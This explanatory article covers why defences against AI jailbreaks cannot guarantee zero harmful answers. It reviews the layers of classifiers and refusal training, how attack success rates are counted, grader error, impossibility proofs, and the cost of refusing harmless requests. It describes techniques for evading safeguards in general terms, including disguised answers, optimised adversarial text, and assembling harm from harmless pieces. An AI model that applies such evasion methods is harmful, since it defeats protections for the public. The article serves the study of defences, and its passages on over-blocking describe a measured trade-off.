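# Why jailbreak defences cannot guarantee zero harmful responses, and what disclaimers to users should say

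## What a jailbreak defence does and how its failures are counted

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it gives an answer its safeguards should prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon. Most jailbreaks target large language models, which reply to users in text and have learned dangerous information from their training data. The companies that build these models train them to decline harmful requests and add further checks. A defence, or safeguard, is any measure that prevents, blocks or detects harmful answers.

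No defence has yet stopped every harmful answer in testing, and developers do not promise one that will. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its notice announcing the return of a Claude model to service, that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It is hard to state how much gets through, because the published percentages depend on where testers look for failures and on what they count in the numerator and denominator.

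### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. In a well-defended system, the request first goes to an input classifier. This is a separate model, usually smaller than the one it protects, that scores a text for harmfulness and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained theirs on examples that another model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A classifier misses a harmful request when the request resembles nothing in the training examples or when its score falls short of the threshold. The developer cannot lower the threshold without blocking more harmless requests.

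Sometimes a request can't be recognised as harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes requests that often became recognisable as harmful only once the model had begun to answer. Defences can also miss harmful requests because of steps taken to save money. In one of the paper's systems, a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one, so a harmful request that the cheap classifier clears never reaches the more accurate one.

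If the request gets through, the model may still decline. Refusal training teaches it to do so from examples, but this training may not generalise to requests unlike those examples. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) showed how badly it can fail in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They reasoned that every defence has to define harmful output and then enforce the definition, and that either stage can fail. To test enforcement alone, they forbade models from writing the word "purple", a rule that leaves nothing to interpret. After training with the better of their methods, three small models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. When the researchers added text to the questions that an algorithm had optimised against the models, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

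Chance also affects whether a model refuses. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can draw a refusal now and an answer a minute later. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one answer per request, they recorded no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer by the strictest of their three scoring methods, and about 42% did by an informal reading by hand.

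The output classifier built by Sharma's team scores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes it, and stops the answer once the score passes the threshold. It can miss an answer that looks harmless unless read alongside the request, so Cunningham's team moved to a classifier that scores the two together. Disguising an answer also makes it less accurate, by an amount that depends on the disguise. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in the normal way, but 32.3% and 49% under two such disguises. Software faults also cause misses. One apparent success against the 2025 system came from an error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had already flagged the answer.

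The last safeguard is monitoring, and Anthropic lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among Fable 5's safeguards. This analysis can lead the developer to act against an account or build a new classifier, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read, and a single request may not form a pattern. A harmful answer therefore reaches the user when all the earlier checks fail, and the same disguise may get a request past several of them.

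### Developer, deployer and user

The developer, which builds the model or the defence, can retrain the model, adjust the thresholds and, if it runs the service itself, examine the traffic to find which check failed. After outside researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained another classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more harmless coding requests to be blocked.

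The deployer puts the model into a product or service, such as a bank's customer chatbot. The deployer chooses the model, writes the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and can add its own filters and check its users' conversations. It usually cannot inspect the developer's classifiers or their thresholds. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its parameters, the deployer can alter or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded. A company that offers its own model to the public is both developer and deployer.

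The user sees the request and the reply but can change only the request. The user often cannot tell from a refusal alone whether it came from the model or a filter. Anthropic does notify users when it blocks a request to Fable 5, and then passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Many outside testers know no more about a system than its users do. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test by an industry and academic consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assumed that testers had no access to model weights, hidden instructions or safety classifiers. Testers in that position can report that a system gave a harmful answer, but they can't tell which layer failed or how often real users get harmful answers.

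### Plain requests and jailbreak attempts

A defence can fail even when a person asks for something forbidden without attempting a jailbreak. The MLCommons team put 264 harmful requests in 11 categories to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the rewritten ones.

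The team kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a screening round, so the plain figure does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers when the requests were rewritten as jailbreaks, perhaps because they recognised the disguise or did not understand the request.

Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else, whereas a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice carrying out a complex process needs reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row. The threshold for "wide" varies between tests. Their 2025 test had ten target questions, and a full success meant getting answers to all ten in at least half the detail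 that an unguarded model gives. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a technique got answers to more than five. Getting six answers would therefore count as a high-risk vulnerability in the later test but not as a full success in the earlier one.

### Two rates and their denominators

Two fractions describe how often a defence fails:

Attack success rate = attack attempts that produce an answer the tester judges harmful ÷ all attack attempts in the test

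Residual failure rate = harmful requests that still get a harmful answer with the defence in place ÷ all harmful requests

The attack success rate is measured in a test, whose designers choose the attacks. The residual failure rate describes a defence in use, which receives both plain harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. If jailbreak attempts make up a share m of harmful requests, and the defence fails at rate b on plain requests and at rate a on jailbreak attempts, the residual failure rate is (1 − m)b + ma. With the MLCommons figures for b and a, the same models have a residual failure rate of 11.2% when jailbreak attempts make up 1% of harmful requests and 14.9% when they make up half.

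The mix of topics can matter more. In the MLCommons test, 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe answers, compared with 20.31% of plain requests for sexual content. Some test sets also include requests that there is no reason to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test set and found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Answers to harmless requests raise the reported failure rate even though the defence has not failed.

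The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. Many published attack success rates are measured per harmful goal rather than per attempt, and a goal counts as a success if any attempt on it worked. Suppose testers pursue 100 goals with 50 attempts each, and 60 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 goals. The rate is 1.2% per attempt and 20% per goal. Now suppose the 5,000 attempts are one day's harmful requests to a live service, sent by 400 people, 12 of whom get at least one harmful answer. The rate is then 3% per user, and the service has given 60 harmful answers that day. If traffic doubles, the daily number of harmful answers doubles, while the three percentages stay the same.

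Researchers have compared attack success rates that were counted in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival, because Huang's method had 392 tries at each goal and the rival had only one. Cunningham's team used a different unit, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that hired attackers found per thousand queries. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against an older system, or 0.0187 per thousand. Each vulnerability is a whole technique, and the count leaves out all narrower successes, so the result does not mean that a harmful request has a one-in-53,000 chance of succeeding.

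### What repetition does to a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, that is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
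| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a defence fails one-tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much effort and money each attempt takes.

The "at least one" rule suits an attacker who needs only one answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a stricter rule, which counts a goal only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that all of them do is p^k. An attack that works half the time scores 97% over five attempts under the first rule and 3% under the second.

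Real attempts are not independent, so the simple formula can overestimate or underestimate how many goals will be broken. One reason is that goals differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success on ten of 100 goals and no chance on the other ninety, the average success rate is 0.1% per attempt. At that rate, the formula predicts that 63% of goals will be broken after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure cannot exceed 10%. Feng, Liu and colleagues modelled this spread of difficulty in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). In their model, the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly as N^−α, where α depends on how many goals are very hard to break. This is much slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula.

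Their experiments also show the opposite error, which is to underestimate the risk. If testers try each goal 100 times and apply the formula to each goal separately, they will predict that any goal with no successes will never succeed. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, this method predicted success on 77% of goals after 1,000 attempts, but the measured figure was 93%.

Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises p as they go and makes the actual probability higher than the formula gives. Resending the same text to a classifier that always gives it the same score gains nothing, which makes the actual probability lower. It is also lower if the developer closes the account or retrains the classifier partway through. The 63% is therefore too high as a forecast for a varied set of goals with an average p of 0.1%, and may be too low for a persistent attacker who improves with practice.

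### The grader

A grader decides whether each answer in a test was harmful. The grader may be a person, another language model with written criteria, or a list of refusal phrases, in which case any answer containing none of the phrases counts as a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues had a model award points for specific items of technical content and compared the total with that of an unguarded model. The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, Nguyen and colleagues obtained a success rate of 96.0% with a phrase list, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 answers they examined, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

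A grader can miss a harmful answer, which lowers the reported failure rate, or count a safe answer as harmful, which raises it. If t is the true rate, h the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly counts, the reported rate is on average ht + f(1 − t). Suppose h = 90% and f = 2%. For a weak defence with a true rate of 50%, the reported rate is 46%, which is slightly too low. For a strong defence with a true rate of 0.5%, it is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, because almost all the answers are safe and the 2% of them wrongly counted as harmful outnumber the real failures.

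A grader can mistake safe answers for harmful ones or harmful answers for safe ones, and the balance between these errors can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a grader wrongly counts 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, it will record an attack as succeeding on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if every answer was safe.

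Few teams publish their grader's error rates, but the MLCommons team did. On a set of human-labelled answers, its grader passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and counted 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. With those error rates, the grader would count at least 37.9% of any model's answers as unsafe, but the overall rates on the benchmark were 11.08% and 18.65%. The grader must therefore have made fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the human-labelled answers, so readers cannot correct the published rates by simple subtraction. Nine people labelled the first 40 of the human-labelled answers and agreed well on whether each was unsafe, but only one person labelled the other 819. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

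## Whether any filter can be proved to stop every harmful request

Testers can try only a small fraction of possible requests, so a developer would need a mathematical proof to promise zero harmful answers. Several researchers have argued that no such proof can exist, because every useful defence must fail on some request.

A system that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Any valid proof that harmful answers are unavoidable must therefore assume that the system stays useful in some way, and its conclusion no longer applies if a developer gives up that usefulness. The proof must also be about whether requests are harmful, not about some other property of text.

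### An argument from the limits of proof

Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broadest claim. He argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no set of guardrails, his term for defences of every kind, can block every prompt that a system's operator has forbidden. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026.

He builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms covers arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can check its proofs, some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version about the lengths of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but for most strings of a million random digits, no program is much shorter than the string itself. Chaitin showed that for any such set of axioms there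 is a length n for which it is impossible to prove, for any particular string, that every program printing it is longer than n, even though this is true of infinitely many strings.

Vassilev uses Π for the operator's policy and Γ for the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. His central theorem is that for every checker C there is a true statement T for which no proposed proof p makes C(T, p) = 1.

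The proof begins by showing that Γ is infinite, since adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy also blocks. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so T is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. A program can search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n. If it printed an x, T would be false for that x. The checker accepts only true statements, so for such n it never accepts a proof of T for any blocked prompt.

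This reasoning is sound if a program can list the blocked prompts, but it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement concerns only the length of the programs that print x, not whether x is harmful or whether the system answers it. Since x comes from Γ, the policy blocks it by definition. If a system refuses everything, its Γ contains every prompt and the theorem still holds, but no prompt evades the policy.

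Earlier in the article, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of T, that x is an adversarial prompt that is unacceptable under the policy, but his proof does not use it. He has therefore proved a version of Chaitin's theorem for blocked prompts. He extends this to jailbreaks by analogy, arguing that guardrails must leave some harmful prompts uncaught because axioms leave some truths unproved.

Real models accept prompts only up to a fixed length, the context window, so Γ is finite. Vassilev has a second theorem for finite Γ, and its proof has two cases. In one, programs of length n or less can output every blocked prompt. T is then false for every blocked prompt and the checker correctly rejects it, so this case does not produce the true but unprovable statement needed to prove the theorem.

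In the other case, some blocked prompt has no program that short, and Vassilev repeats the earlier argument, which works only if n is large. But a program can always print a prompt by containing it word for word, so n cannot be much larger than the longest prompt. With a context window of a million tokens, at about four characters per token and eight bits per character, the longest prompt is about 32 million bits. The search program has to include whatever decides which prompts are blocked. If that is a classifier with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, it is 16 billion bits long, or 500 times the length of the longest prompt. Unless someone can describe the classifier far more briefly, the search program is longer than n and there is no contradiction.

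Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the harmful ones exists, and a filter that matches it is logically possible. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million-token window allows 10^5,000,000 different prompts of full length, so Vassilev is right that no organisation could test them all. This rules out proof by exhaustive testing, but it does not show that any given filter lets a harmful prompt through.

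### What logic does prove about harmful programs

Rice's theorem, from 1953, gives a real impossibility result for requests to run computer programs. It shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the theorem to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs on a computer. They call a program dangerous if it behaves exactly like some known dangerous program. Rice's theorem rules out a guardrail that blocks all the dangerous programs and no others, because such a guardrail would decide which programs behave that way.

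Here the mathematics does concern what the guardrail has to detect, but it rules out only a perfect separation of dangerous programs from harmless ones. A guardrail could still block every dangerous program if it also blocked some harmless ones. A developer could also still prove that one particular agent is safe, because the result rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every agent.

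Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used it in *LLM Censorship* to argue that filters cannot reliably recognise harmful code, but conceded that it does not strictly apply to real computers. Franco and Gershenson consider a guardrail that checks only what programs do within a fixed number of steps. It can identify exactly which programs are dangerous within that limit, but it will miss a slower program that does the same harm later on a faster machine. Checking a bounded agent is possible in principle, but they report that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

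### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can fail just because it has much less computing power than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which the person who sets them can solve quickly but which take anyone else a long series of steps.

The puzzle starts with two secret prime numbers, whose product n is public. The solver receives n, a number r and a number t, and has to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat with the result, for t squarings in all. The setter, who knows the primes, can replace the exponent with a much smaller one.

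For example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that n = 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets the same answer from 2^4 = 16 without the ten squarings. 77 is easy to factor, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long. Cryptographers also believe, but have not proved, that using many computers at once does not speed up the squaring, and the theorem depends on this assumption.

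The theorem involves a source G of varied, innocent prompts and an existing model M. For any such G and M, there are a second source G′ and a modified model M′ with the following properties:

- For any harmful request m from a fixed set, G′ can produce an innocent-looking prompt to which M′ responds almost exactly as M would respond to m.
- On almost all prompts from G, M′ behaves exactly as M does.
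- For any filter F that is much faster than the model, |Pr(F accepts a prompt from G) − Pr(F accepts a prompt from G′)| ≤ δ, where δ shrinks towards zero as the puzzles get larger.

If F accepts 99% of innocent prompts and δ is 0.1 percentage points, F accepts at least 98.9% of the prompts that hide a harmful request. To block those prompts, F would have to block innocent ones at nearly the same rate. A filter that rejects every prompt would stop all the harmful requests without contradicting the theorem, but it would be useless.

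The proof works by hiding information in random choices. A program that writes varied text makes many random choices, and G′ replaces some of them with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone without the solution, the encrypted request looks random, so the prompt looks like any other from G. The filter doesn't have enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but M′ has enough to recover the puzzle, solve it, decrypt the request and answer it.

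The proof's weakest point is M′, a model built to look for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues accept that M′ is contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Even so, the theorem shows only that some models cannot be protected by a fast external filter, not that any model now in use is one of them.

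The formal statement also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. If the model runs in time t, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The statement doesn't cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's time, because t/10 eventually exceeds any such power of t.

If the filter is as strong as the model, it can solve the puzzle and the main theorem no longer applies. Ball and colleagues have versions of the theorem that hold against stronger filters, but these require the model either to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker uses to hide requests. They also question whether a filter as strong as the model makes sense, because it would be expensive, would need safeguards of its own, and could replace the model if the developer trusted it. A developer willing to pay could still run such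 a filter. The theorems cover only filters that sit outside the model, not methods that examine its internal workings.

The result for output filters is stronger in one way, since even a filter with more computing time than the model may be unable to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. But the proof assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly, and defines it so that recognising it requires solving a very long puzzle. Ball and colleagues grant that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of hard-to-recognise harm is a complex business plan that subtly steers a company towards excluding certain clients. The theorem therefore has little bearing on plainly written weapon instructions.

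### Harmful knowledge that survives training

The next argument concerns the model's own refusals. Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text (pretraining) and later train it to prefer acceptable answers (alignment). Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that the model learns harmful material during pretraining and that alignment does not remove it.

One statistical analysis of jailbreaking divides a prompt into a concept, the information the user wants, and a query, the way the user asks for it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. The analysis's first theorem bounds how far a pretrained model's answers differ from those in the world that produced its training text. For harmful concepts, the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most (R + ϱ)/α. R is the model's error on its training data, ϱ is an allowance for prompts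 outside that data, and α is the share of prompts that concern harmful concepts. If R + ϱ is 0.02 and α is 10%, the bound is 0.2, and the model must reproduce harmful material fairly closely. If α is 1%, the bound is 2, which gives no information because the difference can never exceed 1.

The second theorem covers the aligned model. It defines a jailbreak as a query that raises the total probability of harmful answers to at least a small threshold p. The chance that an attacker can find one is at least

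1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as a increases. The value of a is larger when harmful answers outnumber safe ones and when the attacker can shift the model's answers further. γ measures how strongly training has concentrated the possible models in the region that is too safe for the attacker to reach. If 1 − Φ(a) is 1% and γ is 5, the chance that the attacker can jailbreak the model is at least 1 − 5 × 1%, or 95%.

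The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that harmful answers remain among those the model can give, and that rewording the query can move the model's answers some distance towards them. The usual method of alignment gives good reason to accept the first assumption. It rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result multiplies the earlier probability of each answer e by exp(r(e)/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An answer with a positive probability before training therefore keeps a positive probability afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2-7B by sampling repeatedly with no jailbreak, which fits this account.

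But the remaining probability can be tiny. If a harmful answer's reward is 10β lower than a safe answer's, its probability relative to the safe answer falls by a factor of about 22,000.

The bound is also uninformative where alignment works well. With 1 − Φ(a) still at 1%, it falls to zero once γ reaches 100. If training placed every possible model beyond the attacker's reach, no jailbreak would exist, so a valid bound could not be above zero. Su and colleagues state as a condition that the models must not be concentrated in an extremely safe area. They doubt that training can achieve such concentration, because harmful answers can take so many forms and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones. This view is plausible for current training methods, but the theorem does not prove it.

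Their experiment shows that the rate can still fall. For harmful requests, they changed the training penalty to measure how far the model drifted from the earlier model's response to a safer version of the request. Across plain requests and ten kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% with standard alignment to 37.0% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, another set. The model's score on a ten-point helpfulness test fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

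### Harmful results from harmless answers

A filter could judge every answer correctly and still not prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe how a user might collect permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something the filter would have blocked. For instance, a harmful program may consist of functions that ordinary software also uses. A filter that examines one conversation at a time has no access to the other pieces or to how they fit together. Blocking every piece that could have a harmful use would block a great deal of ordinary work.

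The argument does not rely on cryptography or a specially built model. Its weak point is that the user must already know S and which pieces to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that supplies single letters. Anyone who could arrange the letters into a forbidden text would already have the text, so the model would have contributed nothing. In less extreme cases, how much the model adds depends on the task, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend assessing it case by case. Developers can use monitoring to compare requests from the same account, which can help, but they cannot use it to connect requests sent through unrelated accounts.

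This argument also shows a limit of the failure rates used to compare defences. A user can assemble something dangerous from answers that are each harmless. A grader would then record no failures, so the residual failure rate could be zero. A developer could therefore keep a promise of zero harmful answers without preventing all harm.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that examine only the model's output. They assume that a harmful text remains harmful when encoded if the recipient can decode it, and that the model can apply any code the user specifies. Suppose the filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Then some code turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. The filter can't detect which codes the user has, so it must treat the permitted text as possibly harmful. The same reasoning applies to every output, so a consistent filter must permit everything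 or nothing.

Unlike Rice's theorem, this result holds for texts of limited length, but it counts every conceivable code equally, however unlikely. A code that pairs a particular greeting with a particular weapon recipe already contains the recipe, so a user who has the code gains nothing from the model. Real models also don't apply every code perfectly. Claude Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy on science questions when Cunningham's team had it disguise its answers. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the theorem does not cover a filter that examines the request and the answer together, as the later Anthropic system does.

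### How much usefulness each proof requires

A provider can guarantee zero harmful responses if the system is limited enough. Glukhov and colleagues describe one that accepts only pre-approved inputs and gives only pre-approved outputs. The provider could check every combination in advance, including the combinations of answers that a user might put together. Such a system is in effect a large lookup table. It might suit a company that answers a few hundred standard questions, but it would not do the work people expect from a general-purpose model, and the amount of checking rises steeply with the number of entries.

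The proofs differ in how much usefulness a developer must give up to escape them. Franco and Gershenson's proof covers only guardrails that never block a harmless program, so it doesn't apply to a developer who accepts some false positives. Ball and colleagues' theorem covers filters that accept innocent prompts with high probability, which is closer to what a commercial service needs. Su and colleagues exclude only models that don't give relevant answers, such as one that replies to everything with the same sentence. Glukhov and colleagues' result on encoded outputs applies to any filter that permits some texts and forbids others. Vassilev states no usefulness requirement, so his theorem also holds for a system that refuses everything.

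*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot do all three of these things: rewrite similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. To illustrate, prompts can be placed on a line by harmfulness score, with scores below 1 counting as safe. A defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged keeps every point below 1 in place. If it also moves neighbouring points to neighbouring places, it must keep the point at exactly 1 in place too, and that point is not safe.

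A complete defence is possible if it may change safe prompts freely. It can replace every prompt with the same safe one, but then every user gets the same response.

The result's weakness is that it treats prompts as points on a continuous line. Real prompts are separate strings of text, and a classifier that blocks everything above a threshold makes the kind of sudden jump that the theorem excludes. Bhatt and colleagues list classifiers, output filters, refusal training and human review among the defences their main result does not cover. The unavoidable point may also be only borderline, since its score is exactly at the threshold. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts remain, Bhatt and colleagues also have to assume that harmfulness rises faster near that point than the rewriting can reduce it.

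In practice, developers choose a position between answering everything and refusing everything, and pay for greater safety by refusing more harmless requests.

### From a possible failure to a failure rate

A proof that some harmful prompt will get through a filter does not show how hard that prompt is to find. Suppose one defence fails on one attempt in a thousand and another on one in a billion, and each attempt costs an attacker one cent. If the attempts are independent, the first success costs about $10 on average against the first defence and about $10 million against the second. An impossibility theorem would apply equally to both. Testers can measure the difference in difficulty by recording how long skilled people take to find a jailbreak.

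Some of the theorems address how difficult jailbreaking is, but they don't give a success rate for a deployed system. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the harmful prompts are easy to produce, but only for the model built to accept them. The probability in Su and colleagues' theorem is the chance that training produces a model for which a jailbreak exists, not the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a jailbreak in their sense yields a harmful answer with probability p on each try, getting one may still take about 1/p tries, or a thousand if p is 0.1%.

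The theorems therefore give a developer good reason not to guarantee zero harmful responses across all models, requests and kinds of harm. They do not establish a minimum failure rate for a particular product, and they give no reason to think better defences are pointless.

Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a harmful prompt, and that prompts which worked against an old policy may fail against an updated one. In a June 2026 release about the article, NIST set out his three recommendations. Red teams (testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf) should constantly search for new jailbreaks. Developers should keep updating their defences against the jailbreaks found. Organisations should also plan how to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly.

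The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev compares this with conventional software, where finding and using a previously unknown flaw has often taken a state's resources. He expects AI systems to be harder to defend because they take ordinary language as input, which offers countless ways to hide a harmful intention. Attackers may also soon use a weakness found in one company's system against another's.

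This advice follows from the ambiguity of language, the impossibility of testing every prompt and the record of successful attacks, so it holds even without Gödel's theorem. It also replaces a promise of zero harmful responses with a target that developers can try to measure, although neither the article nor the release specifies how difficult an attack should be. The answer would depend on the attacker's resources and the value of a successful jailbreak.

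## Why blocking more harmful requests means refusing more harmless ones

A developer cannot guarantee zero harmful answers but can choose how close to zero to get, mainly by setting the score above which a safety classifier blocks a request. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, this threshold might be 0.8.

The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so no threshold can separate them without mistakes. For example, a toxicologist's blunt question about a poison may score higher than a poisoner's careful one. If the developer lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the system also blocks every request that scores between those values, whoever sent it. False negatives therefore fall or stay the same, while false positives rise or stay the same.

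### The price of one more blocked request

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The developer is choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests detected | 99% | 99.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful requests that pass each day | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked each day | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
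| Harmless share of all blocked requests | 91% | 99% |

The lower threshold blocks nine more harmful requests a day, but also about 90,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each extra harmful request. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so most blocked requests are harmless even at the higher threshold, and a block is weak evidence that a user meant harm.

Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm done by letting a harmful request through, R the harm done by refusing a harmless one, and p the probability that a given request is harmful. Blocking is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)R, or equivalently when p is greater than R/(M + R). If M is 10,000 times R, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that threshold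 are harmless. A developer might accept refusing them when the subject is nerve agents, but probably not when it is rude jokes.

Any one classifier has this trade-off, but a better classifier can reduce both errors because it separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests more clearly. When Sharma and colleagues held the false-positive rate fixed, larger classifiers and more training data generally raised the share of jailbreaks detected. The developer still has to set a threshold, but has better options.

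### Requests with no agreed label

Even the best classifier will make some errors, because people disagree about which requests are harmful. Many questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer serves harmless and harmful purposes. Suppose 100 people submit the same software and ask for its security flaws. Ninety-five maintain the software and five want to break into it. A classifier that reads only the text gives all 100 requests the same score, so the system either refuses 95 harmless users or helps five attackers. To do better, the developer needs information about the users. Anthropic used such information when it limited the release of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

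In cybersecurity, attack requests often closely resemble valuable defensive ones, which is partly why Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the field for their tests at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their security experts labelled requests to review code for vulnerabilities as harmless when the review was part of secure development. Anthropic puts finding vulnerabilities in an "ambiguous" category, which Fable 5's classifiers block. Refusing such a review would therefore be a false positive under Google's labels but correct under Anthropic's policy. Each policy may be reasonable for its own model, since the models have different capabilities, but a false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows who decided which requests were harmless.

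A disputed definition also causes false negatives. Kim and colleagues distinguish the outputs that really are unsafe from the approximate set that a developer defines in writing or by example. Even if a defence enforces the developer's definition perfectly, an attacker can still obtain an unsafe answer that the definition misses. Harmless answers that the definition covers become false positives.

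Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grading in Anthropic's 2025 tests also had difficulty separating ordinary knowledge from information that would help someone do harm. The highest-scoring attacks mostly reworded the questions to look innocent or drew out very long answers that earned points through their length.

### Enforcing a definition that nobody disputes

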